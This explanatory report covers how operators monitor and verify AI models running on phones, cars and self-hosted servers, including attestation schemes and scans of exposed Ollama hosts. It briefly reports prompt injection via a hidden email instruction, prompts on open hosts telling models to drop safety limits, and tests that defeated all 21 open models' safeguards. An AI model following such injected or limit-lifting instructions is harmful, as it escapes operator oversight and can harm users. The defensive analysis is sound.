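# Monitoring AI models that run on edge devices

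## What an operator loses when a model runs on the device

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on a device, such as a phone or a camera, instead of in a distant data centre. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect on 15 July 2026, defines it as AI that runs and makes decisions "on or near the device where data is generated". Its examples include phone assistants, smart sensors, drones, self-driving vehicles, factory controllers and medical diagnostic equipment. Developers usually still train the model centrally, then send the finished version to the devices.

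A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and there are often billions of them. In a simple spam filter, one weight might determine how much the word "prize" counts towards classifying an email as spam. Inference means running the trained model on a new input, as when the filter classifies an incoming email.

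The operator is the organisation responsible for the model after it ships. It may have built the model, sold the device or taken charge of a fleet of devices. Through monitoring, the operator tries to find out from a distance what state the model is in and what it has done. A cloud operator can get much of this information with little extra effort because the model runs on machines it controls. An operator loses that easy access when the model runs on the device instead.

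### The same request in two places

Suppose someone photographs a hospital letter and asks an assistant to explain it. If the model runs in the cloud, the phone sends the picture and an account identifier to the operator's server. Software there checks the account, may screen the request for misuse, runs the model and returns the answer. The operator can keep a copy of the question and the reply.

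A local model's weights are already stored on the phone. The phone's processor does the arithmetic, and the explanation appears on the screen. No message has to leave the phone, so the model works in flight mode.

The user may not notice any difference, but the operator can no longer see the exchange. On a server it could have searched a month of requests for signs of abuse, or looked up what the assistant told this patient after a complaint. On the phone, no record exists unless a developer wrote code to keep one, and then the record sits on a device that belongs to somebody else. (A cloud operator can also give up this power deliberately. Apple runs its larger models on a server system called Private Cloud Compute, and says that the system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, Apple included. Apple still controls which model those servers run.)

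Replacing the model gets slower too. If the assistant misreads drug doses, a cloud operator can load corrected weights, and every later request uses them. When the model runs on phones, each phone has to download the corrected version, which is often several gigabytes. A phone that is switched off, offline or out of storage keeps the old version.

Some phones cannot run the new model. Google's built-in phone model, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). That August, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that Google's list of phones supporting the next generation, Gemini Nano 4, had seven phones on it. Similarly, Apple's most capable on-device model needs 12 GB of memory, which excludes the standard iPhone 17, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires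 iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). An operator can still repair the older model for the older phones, but it then has several models in use at once and must track which device has which, whereas a cloud operator could retire all but one.

The operator also loses the power to cut off a user. A cloud operator that catches a user breaking its rules can block the account, but a local model needs no account to run. For example, macOS 27 shipped with Apple's larger on-device model, and Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, found that any script on the computer can call it with one typed command. Unless the operator has built in a permission that expires, it cannot revoke a user's access.

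How much of this an operator loses depends on how much control it has over the device. A company that runs a managed fleet, meaning devices it can identify, configure and update, keeps much of it. For example, it can push a new model to its factory gateways overnight and see which ones failed to install it. An app maker keeps less. It can use Apple's Core AI framework to run its own models on Apple devices, but it controls only its app, and the phone's owner decides whether to update it. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no channel for getting data back from the devices that run them.

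Moving the model onto the device also exposes it to tampering, which is hardly a problem in a data centre. The device is in someone else's hands, and that person, a thief or malicious software may change the model artefacts, which are the files that shape the model's behaviour. These include the weights, the standing instructions and the policies that limit the model's actions. A small edit can be enough to cause harm. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives an example without machine learning, in which someone changes the trigger of a safety alarm from 150 pounds per square inch to 500. The system keeps running normally, but the alarm stays silent when it should sound.

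### Most of the way to the device, but seldom all of it

Real systems often mix the two cases compared so far. The Canadian guidance describes edge AI as "often hybrid", with devices processing data locally but relying on the cloud for model updates, coordination, telemetry (measurements that a device sends back to its operator) or help with requests they cannot handle. A system is edge AI if the inference and decisions happen locally, even if it is connected to a network.

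Apple's current family has two models that run on the device and three that run on servers. The most capable server model handles jobs that need complex reasoning or software tools. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), the launch post of a company that compresses models to fit small devices, recommends a similar division, with private and easier tasks going to the local model and the hardest steps going to the cloud.

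The operator of a hybrid system therefore has a connection, at least some of the time, over which it can deliver updates and receive reports. But the requests that reach its server are not a representative sample of all requests. Under PrismML's division, the server receives the hard requests and the device keeps the sensitive ones, so an operator that studied only its server logs would learn least about medical letters, private messages and whatever else users preferred to keep on the device. Updates and reports also stop while the device is offline, and the Canadian guidance lists delayed patching and delayed oversight among the drawbacks of offline operation.

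### What fits on a device at the end of 2026

These losses matter more because phones can run more than simple models such as spam filters. In *Generative AI at the Edge*, Reddi placed models with more than 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights) mainly in the cloud and wrote that models with 1 to 10 billion already strained most mobile devices. Developers have since moved well past those limits in two ways.

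One way to fit a model on a phone is to store each weight less precisely. Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, takes up about 54 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. A phone with 12 GB of memory leaves about 6 GB for a model, by PrismML's figures, so even a conventionally compressed copy of 18 GB is far too big. PrismML cut the weights to an average of 1.125 bits each, which shrank the model to 3.9 GB, and it now runs on an iPhone 17 Pro.

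The compressed phone version averages 76.1 across 15 benchmarks, against 85.0 for the original. PrismML describes tool calling, the ability to operate other software, as staying within a few points of the original, but its own table shows a drop from 80.0 to 66.0 on those tests. Because the phone version has different weights and behaves somewhat differently, an operator cannot assume that safety test results from the full-size model apply to it.

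The other way is to keep most of the model in storage and load only the useful parts into memory. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model stays in flash storage, and a small component selects which parts to load for each prompt. The Chinese company ModelBest has done something similar with MiniCPM-V 4.7, a 35-billion-parameter model whose weights take up about 15 GB. Loading parts only when they were needed produced 3 tokens (word fragments) per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, too slow to be useful. The company then had the software predict which parts the next step would need and load them early. On the newer iPhone 18 Pro Max, the model reached 20.51 tokens per second with about 3 GB of working memory, and later more than 30, according to 雁秋 (2026), in *把350亿参数模型塞进手机，面壁只完成了第一步*.

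In November, Edge0 (2026) released an open model with 145 billion parameters that runs on a compatible laptop at more than 80 tokens per second, with peak memory of 29 GB. The model writes and runs code, corrects its own errors and checks the results visually.

E2B, a small version of Google's open Gemma 4 model, is a 2.58 GB file, according to Google's *Gemma 4* documentation, and it runs fully offline on Pixel 10 phones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* covers 39 models small enough to fit in 8 GB of memory. An operator can no longer watch a model that runs on the device, and that model may now be an agent, a program that plans a task and carries it out over many steps with access to the user's files and applications.

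### Why people want it anyway

One reason to run a model on the device is speed, because requests don't have to travel to a data centre and back. Reddi considers this essential for robots and for glasses that label what the wearer is looking at. Another reason is reliability, because a local model keeps working in a tunnel or in an operating theatre without internet access.

Cost matters more as agents spread. An agent may call its model hundreds of times in one task, and a cloud provider charges for each call. PrismML says a hundred-step task costs nothing extra on a local model. That is true of the provider's bill, but Edge0 tells its users that hardware and electricity still cost money, and the Canadian guidance adds the expense of managing a fleet over its lifetime. The operator will spend some of its server savings on keeping track of devices.

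Of the reasons for running a model locally, privacy affects monitoring most directly. If the hospital letter never leaves the phone, no server breach can expose it. The Canadian guidance warns that this is not guaranteed, since many devices ship with cloud services switched on by default and may send data out without the owner realising. When the data does stay on the device, the operator can't see it either. Copying every prompt back to a server would restore the operator's view, but it would remove one of the main reasons for running the model locally. Any monitoring that preserves this privacy has to work with less than the full content of what people ask.

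### The vocabulary of checking

An operator that cannot watch the requests can still try to find out what is running on the device. The Canadian guidance recommends several standard security tools for this, each of which covers a gap left by the one before it.

The simplest tool is the cryptographic hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters whether the file is one sentence or a 3.9 GB model. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. An operator that knows the hash of the model it shipped can compare it with the hash of the file on a device.

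A hash shows that two files match, but not who made them. The operator can show that a file is its own by adding a digital signature, which it computes from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one. A phone that carries the operator's public key can reject a model update from an impostor. It may still accept an old update from the operator, because the old signature is still valid.

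The signature check is software, so an intruder who can rewrite the phone's software can delete the check. Secure boot protects the start-up sequence by having each program check the next one's signature before handing over control. A security camera with secure boot won't start if someone has altered its operating system.

That sequence must begin with hardware or code that nothing earlier has checked, called the root of trust. On many phones, it is a small program that the manufacturer permanently builds into the chip. A flaw in that program undermines every later check.

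Secure boot does not help if an attacker takes over the operating system after the phone has started. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the processor isolated so that the main operating system cannot read or alter what runs there. A phone can compare fingerprints inside a TEE so that malicious software that controls the rest of the phone cannot copy the stored print.

All of these work on the device, but the operator is not there. Remote attestation lets the device send someone elsewhere signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running. A carmaker might require such evidence from a car before sending it a new driving model.

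Even a perfect attestation covers only the state of a machine, not what the model does. An unaltered, correctly signed model on a healthy phone can still misread the hospital letter or help someone with a task that the operator forbids. An operator with models on other people's devices therefore needs to find out whether anyone has tampered with the device or the model, whether the model is up to date, and what the model has done.

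## Deciding what must be verified, for whom and against whom

An organisation cannot check a device it does not know it has, so it first needs to list its devices. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants that list to cover any equipment that makes decisions, including simple rule-based automation, because AI features inside a larger product are easy to overlook. The organisation then records what each system does, what could happen if it fails, whether it affects anything physical and whether a person could take over. It labels each system safety-critical, business-critical or operational, and focuses its limited effort on the safety-critical ones.

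The list must also cover what is on each device, because two cameras of the same make may hold different weights, or the same weights with different settings. The Centre's list therefore also includes firmware, models, datasets and configuration files. The operator needs a second list of the people who could interfere, and who belongs on it depends mostly on who controls the device.

### Three degrees of control

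A hospital or factory with a managed fleet is in the best position to verify its devices, because it chose the hardware, can give each device an identity before anyone uses it, and owns the machines it wants checked. Its weak point is record-keeping. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that about 134,000 industrial control systems were reachable by anyone on the internet in early 2026. Roughly 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, often behind a cellular modem at a remote site, where the public registration names the phone company rather than the business that runs the equipment. Even if few of these machines run a modern AI model, the same problem applies to those that do. If the business has lost track of a machine, an outsider who finds it will struggle to notify the business.

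On a consumer phone or laptop, the company that makes the operating system has most of the control. Apple, Google and Microsoft each supply a built-in model and sign the updates, while the buyer owns the device and decides how to use it. An app developer relies on the evidence the operating system provides. The operating system's maker wants to verify that the device runs genuine software, and the user wants to verify that this software handles private data as the maker promised. These interests can conflict, because the maker could learn more about the device by collecting more data from the user.

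Some people install and run models themselves. They are the operators and have nobody to report to. Most of what is known about this group comes from scanning the internet for machines that respond.

### What the scans of self-run models found

The most detailed scan of what these machines can do is *Silent Brothers*, from January 2026, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which maps the internet by scanning it, to look for Ollama, a free program that runs language models on the owner's hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to other machines, which can then use it without a password.

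Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Most were short-lived, and 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool-calling. SentinelLABS considers this the most severe risk in the population, because a stranger who reaches such a host may be able to make it run code or fetch internal documents. That goes a little further than the data, because the hosts reported only that their models could call tools, not whether their owners had connected any.

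At least 201 hosts ran ready-made instructions that told the model to drop its safety limits. The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, according to a Reuters report on the study (Carrier Management, 2026).

*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). On 1,190 servers, the list of installed models included names such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which their developers have never released for download. These were probably small models that someone had renamed. If so, the model name a device reports is not enough to verify which model it runs.

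SentinelLABS calls the overall pattern a "governance inversion". Accountability, which a cloud service concentrates in one company, is spread across thousands of homes and server closets, but nearly all of them depend on a handful of model families from a few laboratories. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 ranked first, second and third by every count the researchers made.

The inversion gives the laboratories less power than the word "dependence" suggests. Meta can decide what to release next, but it cannot recall copies of Llama that people already have. When Reuters asked who is responsible for misuse, Meta declined to discuss developers' responsibilities and pointed to its safety tools and usage guide. Microsoft said it tests for risks in self-hosted and tool-calling use before release. Ollama did not reply. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance argued that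 responsibility becomes shared once a model is released, but that laboratories still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms.

### How far to trust the 175,108

The SentinelLABS figure is far too low as an estimate of how many people run their own models. The scan misses every copy of Ollama that still has its default setting or sits behind a firewall, so it never counts the typical edge deployment, a laptop that runs a model privately.

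A running total of internet addresses far exceeds the number of open hosts that exist at one time. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily scans for Ollama. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total but an average of 13,254 on any given day, and half of the addresses answered on five days or fewer. Home connections often change address, so one computer can also be counted several times.

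Some of the hosts are probably decoys. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Many of those offered dozens of unrelated services at once, which is typical of a honeypot, a fake target that researchers set up to attract attackers. Excluding the suspicious hosts left about 10,600, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions.

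Many of the real hosts are in data centres. SentinelLABS found 32% of its hosts on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and residential networks, though a different classification puts 56% on consumer-type networks. In the year of scans by Xu and colleagues, the five most active networks all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), which surveyed several programs besides Ollama, traced 88,257 of its 320,012 exposed services to Amazon, though it may have counted some of the same decoys.

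A rented server in a data centre is not an edge device, and it is easier to govern because the hosting company has a contract with the customer and can send a warning or switch the machine off. Xu and colleagues found that ten providers accounted for 46.69% of what they observed, and they recommend that those providers alert their customers. Nobody has comparable control over a computer in someone's home. In SentinelLABS's data, between 16% and 19% of hosts could not even be assigned to a type of network.

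The numbers also go out of date quickly. Pogorelec reports that Censys counted 267,915 addresses exposing AI software of all kinds in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people host themselves, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys found two of these panels visible from the internet six days later, and 85,478 by 7 April. A company's list of its AI systems made at New Year would not have included any of these panels.

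### Who might interfere

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what each attacker can reach. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) presents one for AI built into an operating system. It starts from the premise that running a model locally determines where the computation happens, but not which emails and calendar entries the assistant combines, what it remembers afterwards or what it sends on. The paper sorts possible adversaries into seven access classes. The examples here are invented.

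| Class | Adversary | Example on a phone with a built-in assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Author of content that the assistant reads | A stranger hides an instruction to the assistant in an email |
| A1 | App with ordinary permissions | A game uses the assistant to learn about the user's calendar |
| A2 | Service or person that receives a tool's output | A booking site gets more personal details than it needs |
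| A3 | Co-user of the device | A partner searches the assistant's history |
| A4 | Administrator, repairer or forensic examiner | A repair shop copies stored summaries |
| A5 | Operator of a cloud fallback or telemetry service | Server staff see requests that the phone passed on |
| A6 | Malware without full control of the system | An infected app reads files that the assistant left behind |

Each class of attacker calls for different evidence. The stranger in A0 never touches the phone but gets the model to follow a hidden instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model is genuine and its signature is valid, so no check of the device or the weights would reveal a problem. A repairer can open the phone, so the owner would want to check the hardware and the storage. Chung and Badhe insist that a result against one class does not carry over to a stronger one. A vendor's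 statement that a device is "secure" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which class of attacker the device is secure against.

A reseller has no class of its own and fits best beside the repairer. Resale puts both parties at risk, since the buyer may receive a device with altered software and the seller may leave data or working credentials on it. The Canadian Centre advises organisations to wipe retired devices, verify the wipe and revoke the devices' credentials. It also advises them to require hardware that makes these steps possible when they buy devices.

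Some adversaries have authorized access to the device, so even an uncompromised device does not protect users from them. Chung and Badhe mention people in abusive relationships, whose partner may share the device and search the assistant's history, and employees whose company administers the laptop and can read its logs.

Chung and Badhe treat the provider itself, meaning Apple, Google or Microsoft, as "semi-trusted". They assume that it will not deliberately steal everyone's data or forge evidence, but that it may set careless defaults, keep data too long or quietly widen an assistant's access in an update. They exclude a malicious provider because it could read the files, ship a hostile update and fake whatever screen the user checks for reassurance. They also exclude attackers who have taken over the core of the operating system, and attacks on the hardware.

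### When the owner is the adversary

None of the seven classes describes an owner who attacks their own device. That makes sense for a study of privacy, where the owner is the person to protect, but an operator often worries that the owner will be the attacker. For example, a carmaker may limit where its driving model will operate, and some drivers will want to remove that limit.

Treating the owner as an adversary changes what the operator can rely on. Against malware, the owner helps by installing updates, reporting odd behaviour and bringing the car in. But an owner who wants to remove the limit can refuse the update, disconnect the car from the network and work on it for months. A dashboard warning is useless because it would alert the owner rather than the operator, and any check that runs as ordinary software is also under the owner's control. The operator therefore has to rely on evidence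 from hardware that the owner cannot easily alter, and on consequences imposed outside the car, such as blocking the next model download at the server.

How much can be verified depends on how much control the verifier has over the device. In a managed fleet, the owner and the operator are usually the same organisation, so the threats are employees, contractors and intruders. A phone maker can build in a root of trust that works even against the buyer. With a self-run model, the owner chooses the hardware, the operating system and the weights, and no outside party can demand evidence about them.

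Even confirming that the model is unaltered would prove little there. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes tests, with the security research group FAR.AI, in which the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models examined could be defeated. The remaining opportunities to intervene against a determined owner of a self-run model are before release and where the output arrives, such as at a mail provider's spam filter.

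Many people alter their devices to repair them, to study them or to stop them sending data to the maker, and checks that the owner cannot bypass can block these changes as well as dangerous ones. An operator who uses such checks should be able to say what harm to other people justifies them, which is easier for a car than for a writing assistant.

### An audit of four built-in systems

For consumer devices, Chung and Badhe went on to ask how much the makers' own documents establish. They examined four systems:

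- Apple Foundation Models, the interface through which apps use Apple's on-device model
- Apple Private Cloud Compute, the server system for requests that go beyond the device
- Android AICore, the system service that runs Gemini Nano for apps
- Microsoft Recall, which saves snapshots of a Windows user's screen and makes them searchable

They chose one specific function of each system, listed the data sources, tools and routes it included, and rated it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. A 0 requires positive evidence that a control was missing. A 1 means that the documents give evidence of a general control, such as a broad permission. A 2 requires a control designed for that function, and a 3 requires one that the maker enforces and has tested, including after updates. They recorded "undetermined" where the documents left something important unclear.

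| System | Data access | Limits on combining and inferring | Memory and retention | Tools and cloud fallback | Accountability and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

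The absence of 3s is expected, because that level requires test results and Chung and Badhe relied on 24 published sources without testing any devices. The scores therefore measure what the makers have documented, so a well-protected product with thin documentation would score poorly.

Systems with equal scores can also have opposite designs, so a buyer who compared only the scores would miss the most important difference between them. Private Cloud Compute and AICore each score 2 for retention because they have a specified design that does not keep requests. Recall keeps a great deal but also scores 2, because Microsoft documents what it stores and under which retention rules.

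The column on tools and cloud fallback matters most for monitoring, and every entry in it is undetermined. In each case, the documents did not settle some duty to notify, such as whether the user is told before a request goes to Private Cloud Compute. Apple lets users export a report of where their requests went, but a report after the fact doesn't help a clinic that must prevent patient data from leaving the device. The clinic would have to ask Apple for more or test the device itself.

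Apple's published evidence about Private Cloud Compute goes beyond a privacy policy and includes measurements of the server software and an environment in which researchers can inspect it. Ernst & Young also examined Apple's controls for provisioning the servers. Chung and Badhe count that examination as evidence about provisioning only, because it did not cover how the AI service behaves. Their Foundation Models entry covers only the text-only interface of 2025 and leaves out what Apple added in 2026, including the option for developers to send requests to Private Cloud Compute.

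Both authors work for Google, which makes AICore. They used only public documents and published their source records. AICore was rated better than Apple Foundation Models on retention, but its accountability was left undetermined, while Private Cloud Compute and Recall each got a 1. The only independent check was weak. A Google colleague rated the same four systems separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items, but 12 of those items were in dimensions where every system got the same label. They disagreed about AICore's accountability, which the author had rated 1 and the colleague "undetermined". The final table uses the colleague's harsher rating. The study also omits Google's Private AI Compute, so it examined Apple's private cloud but not Google's. Chung and Badhe also propose an event record for comparing devices across a fleet, but they collected no data with it.

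The audit is most useful as a list of things to ask a vendor for. Reading it as a ranking would be a mistake, as Chung and Badhe say.

### One hospital device, four questions

The Canadian Centre suggests that an organisation start with one real device and ask what it decides on its own, what influences those decisions, what happens if it fails or someone compromises it, and what the fallback is. Suppose a hospital has a mobile X-ray unit with a model that checks images for collapsed lungs. If the model flags an image, that image moves to the top of the radiologist's queue.

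The device has little formal authority because a radiologist still reads every image, but it determines which patients wait. At three in the morning, with one radiologist on duty and forty images in the queue, a collapsed lung that the model rates as normal could go unread for hours.

The inputs include the image, the detector's calibration, the weights and the threshold score at which the model raises an alert. Someone could alter any of these. A maintenance contractor can reach the settings, and malware on the hospital network might alter images on their way to the model. The Canadian Centre singles out manipulated images as the danger for diagnostic X-ray systems. The most likely change may come from a staff member who is tired of false alarms and raises the threshold. The device would then miss patients it used to flag, even though there was no attack and the hash of the weights still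 matches.

If the model crashes, staff notice that the alerts have stopped. The altered threshold is worse because the queue looks normal, but the urgent cases are further down. That puts the unit in the safety-critical tier, even though the manufacturer might describe it as a list-sorting tool.

The fallback is to read images in order of arrival and have the technician phone about anyone who looks seriously ill. This works only if staff can switch off the sorting without relying on the model. The Canadian Centre asks for that ability in any safety-relevant system, along with regular tests. A test on a quiet afternoon would not show whether one radiologist can cope with the fallback at night.

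Based on these answers, the hospital needs to verify the model's weights, threshold file, software version and calibration. It should also watch the share of images that the model flags, because a sudden drop could reveal a problem that no file check would catch. The radiologist on duty needs to hear about a failed check that night, while the manufacturer can be told in the morning. The hospital has to guard against the contractor, an intruder on the network and even its own staff. When it eventually sells the unit, it will also have to make sure that the buyer finds no patient images or working passwords on it.

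## Checking a device's state from a distance

The hospital can send a technician to inspect its X-ray unit, but a carmaker has to rely on what its customers' cars report, and altered software could report that everything is normal. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having a protected part of the device measure the rest and sign the results.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published a common vocabulary for checking a device's state remotely as RFC 9334. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles and the messages that pass between them. It leaves the message formats to others, so two products can both follow the RFC and still be unable to read each other's evidence.

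### From power-on to verdict

The attester is the device that has to prove its state. The verifier checks the device's evidence against a policy and reports the result. The relying party acts on that result. It could be a carmaker's server deciding whether to send a car a new driving model. One organisation can fill several roles, and a carmaker might well run the verifier and the model server on the same machine.

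The RFC's example is a device with three layers of software: start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader, and the core of the operating system. When the device powers on, the start-up code computes a hash of the bootloader and stores it where the bootloader cannot change it. The bootloader then measures the operating system in the same way before starting it, and the operating system can then measure an application. Each layer measures the next because a program that measured itself could report a false result. Nothing measures the start-up code, which is the root of trust, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

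Unlike secure boot, measurement by itself blocks nothing. It leaves a record, and somebody elsewhere decides whether the record is acceptable.

The verifier also has to know that the evidence is new. Otherwise an attacker could save evidence from a healthy car, change the car's software, and then send the old evidence. The usual defence is a nonce, a random number that the verifier picks for one exchange and sends to the device. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements, using its attestation key, a secret key kept in protected hardware. If the nonce comes back and the signature is valid, the device must have signed after the verifier sent the nonce.

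The measurements themselves can still be old. A car that started three weeks ago and has only now connected to a network may sign three-week-old values, and Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for their freshness. A signed timestamp would avoid the extra round trip for the nonce, but many trusted execution environments have no trusted clock of their own. For a large fleet, a server can periodically broadcast a new identifier to all devices, so the verifier doesn't have to store a nonce for each one. An attacker who can delay the broadcasts may be able to pass off old evidence as current.

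Next, the verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the known-good measurements that usually come from the manufacturer. The policy may require an exact match, a match with any value in a set, or a number within a range. A fleet partway through an update needs a set, because both the old and new versions are legitimate.

The result may be a yes or no, or a longer list of findings. The relying party applies its own policy to the result, so a carmaker could accept a result for a map update but reject the same result for a new driving model.

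A single device in a fleet may contain many computers, as a car does, and a verdict on one of them covers only that one. For such devices, the RFC describes a lead attester, which collects evidence from the other computers and sends it on together. A healthy device may also belong to someone other than the operator. A company would not want every healthy laptop of the right make on its network, so it needs a list of individual device keys as well as a list of good software.

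### Two routes for the evidence

In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer.

Suppose a company runs delivery robots that have to open doors in a hundred buildings. The passport model suits it well. Each robot gets a result from the verifier in the morning and presents it at every door. A door controller needs only the verifier's public key to check the result, so it can do this even when it is offline. But if someone compromises a robot at ten o'clock, the robot still holds a valid result until that result expires. A short expiry limits the damage but locks robots out when they cannot reach the verifier to renew.

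The background-check model suits the operator's own model server better. Before releasing new weights, the server can request evidence with a fresh nonce and act on the result within seconds. The verifier has to be reachable for every decision, which is a small burden if the same company runs both the server and the verifier.

Keeping evidence confidential matters more when the relying party is an outsider, because in the background-check model the outsider receives the raw evidence. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence can contain personal information and can help an attacker find devices with weak firmware. A fleet can use the passport model for the doors and the background-check model for the model server.

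### A phone applies for a driving licence

Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes how an Android phone obtains a digital credential, such as a driving licence. The issuer ties the licence to a secret key on the phone and wants proof that nobody can copy the key to another phone. An operator could ask for the same proof before sending a model to a phone.

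The issuer's server first sends a nonce to the app on the phone. The app uses Android's key store to create a new key pair, with the nonce as the challenge. Protected hardware generates the pair, keeps the private key and produces a certificate for the public key. The certificate includes a block of data describing the key and the phone, and the app sends the certificate to the issuer. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines the fields in this block.

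The issuer compares the challenge field with the nonce it sent, which rules out a certificate from an earlier exchange. It then checks whether the key is in ordinary software, a trusted execution environment, or StrongBox, Android's name for a separate security chip. The issuer can set a minimum, which is the trusted execution environment by default.

Requiring StrongBox would be safer but would exclude many phones. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) cites an estimate that 45% of Android devices had a security chip in 2023. It also reports that generating an RSA-2048 key, a common type, on a Pixel 8 took 9.22 seconds in StrongBox, compared with 1.93 seconds in the trusted execution environment.

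The boot state has four possible values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The chain of signatures runs unbroken from the manufacturer's key to the operating system |
| Self-signed | The chain is unbroken but starts from a key that the user installed |
| Unverified | The bootloader is unlocked, so anyone holding the phone can change the system |
| Failed | The phone's own check failed, and the other boot fields carry no guarantee |

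A neighbouring field holds a hash of the key at the start of that chain. The issuer can use this hash to tell user-installed operating systems apart.

The patch level is a date written in digits, so 201808 means the August 2018 security patch. Separate fields give the patch dates of the phone maker's own components and of the system's core. The issuer decides the oldest patch date it will accept.

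The application identity consists of the app's package name, its version and a hash of the developer's signing certificate. It is weaker evidence than the boot state because Android supplies it and the protected hardware does not check it. The Android Open Source Project calls it the platform's "belief". An issuer should therefore rely on the application identity only if the boot state shows an operating system the issuer trusts, since a device with an unlocked bootloader could report any package name.

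These fields are only as trustworthy as the signature on them, so the issuer follows the chain of certificates up to a root certificate that belongs to Google, checking that each certificate is signed by the one above it. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to do this on a separate server, because a compromised phone might approve its own evidence.

The list of acceptable roots also needs updating. Google scheduled a new root for February 2026 and planned for all phones that receive their attestation keys over the network to use it by 10 April. Older phones, whose keys were installed at the factory, keep using the old one. A verifier without the new root would have started rejecting healthy phones that spring, so a sudden rise in failures may be due to an outdated list rather than an attack.

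Finally, the issuer looks up every certificate in the chain on Google's revocation list. Google revokes certificates whose attestation keys have leaked, typically within several days of discovering the leak. Until then, someone with a leaked key can sign false evidence.

If every check passes, Google says the issuer knows that the key has the stated properties and is in hardware "that Google believes to be secure". The issuer acts as both verifier and relying party, and Google vouches for the hardware.

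### Three services compared

That exchange uses Android Key Attestation, which gives the developer's server the raw fields to judge. Google also offers Play Integrity, in which its own servers make the judgement. According to MacDonald and Herwig's *AttestLens* (2026), the phone gathers evidence and sends it to Google's servers, which return a signed and encrypted token with verdicts on the app, the device and the user. The app then passes the token to the developer's server, as in the passport model.

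Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains what the device labels have meant since May 2025. The basic label indicates a physical Android device, possibly with an unlocked bootloader. The device label requires a locked bootloader and an operating system image from a Google-certified manufacturer. The strong label also requires security updates from the past year.

These labels save a developer a lot of work, but Google decides what they mean. Google expected the new update requirement to reduce the number of strong responses by about 14.5%. A developer that admitted only phones with the strong label would have lost some users without changing its own code, unless it had followed Google's instructions for keeping the old definition.

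The app verdict shows whether the request came from an unmodified copy of the app that Google Play recognises, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. Google's *Integrity verdicts* instructs developers to confirm that the request details in the token match the original request before reading any verdict. Otherwise, the token might belong to another request.

Apple's equivalent is App Attest. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* assigns verification to the developer's server. The server sends a one-time challenge and receives a certificate for a key on the device. It checks the certificate against Apple's root certificate and confirms that it belongs to the right app. The app can then sign important requests with the device's key. Each signed request includes a counter that must be higher than the last one, so the server can detect a copied request.

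Apple has added fields for the app's version and how it reached the device, such as through the App Store or as a developer's test build. Apple has also extended the service to macOS 27, according to *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026). For a Mac, the server must also check a fixed value that corresponds to the computer's full security settings. Apple's list of checks for an iPhone doesn't include patch level or boot state, so an operator that wants to turn away out-of-date iPhones must get the patch level from another source.

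| | Android Key Attestation | Google Play Integrity | Apple App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | Where a key is stored, how the phone started, its patch level and which app asked | Whether the device is certified, the app unmodified and the user licensed through Google Play | That a key is on genuine Apple hardware and belongs to a genuine copy of the app |
| Who verifies | The developer's server | Google's servers | The developer's server |
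| What the developer receives | Detailed fields | Verdicts in a signed token | A certificate, then signed requests |
| Protection against replay | Challenge when the phone makes the key | Nonce or hash of the request | Challenge and a rising counter |

None of the three would help with a factory gateway that runs ordinary Linux. Its operator would have to build the same steps on a security chip in the gateway and run its own verifier.

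### What a pass leaves open

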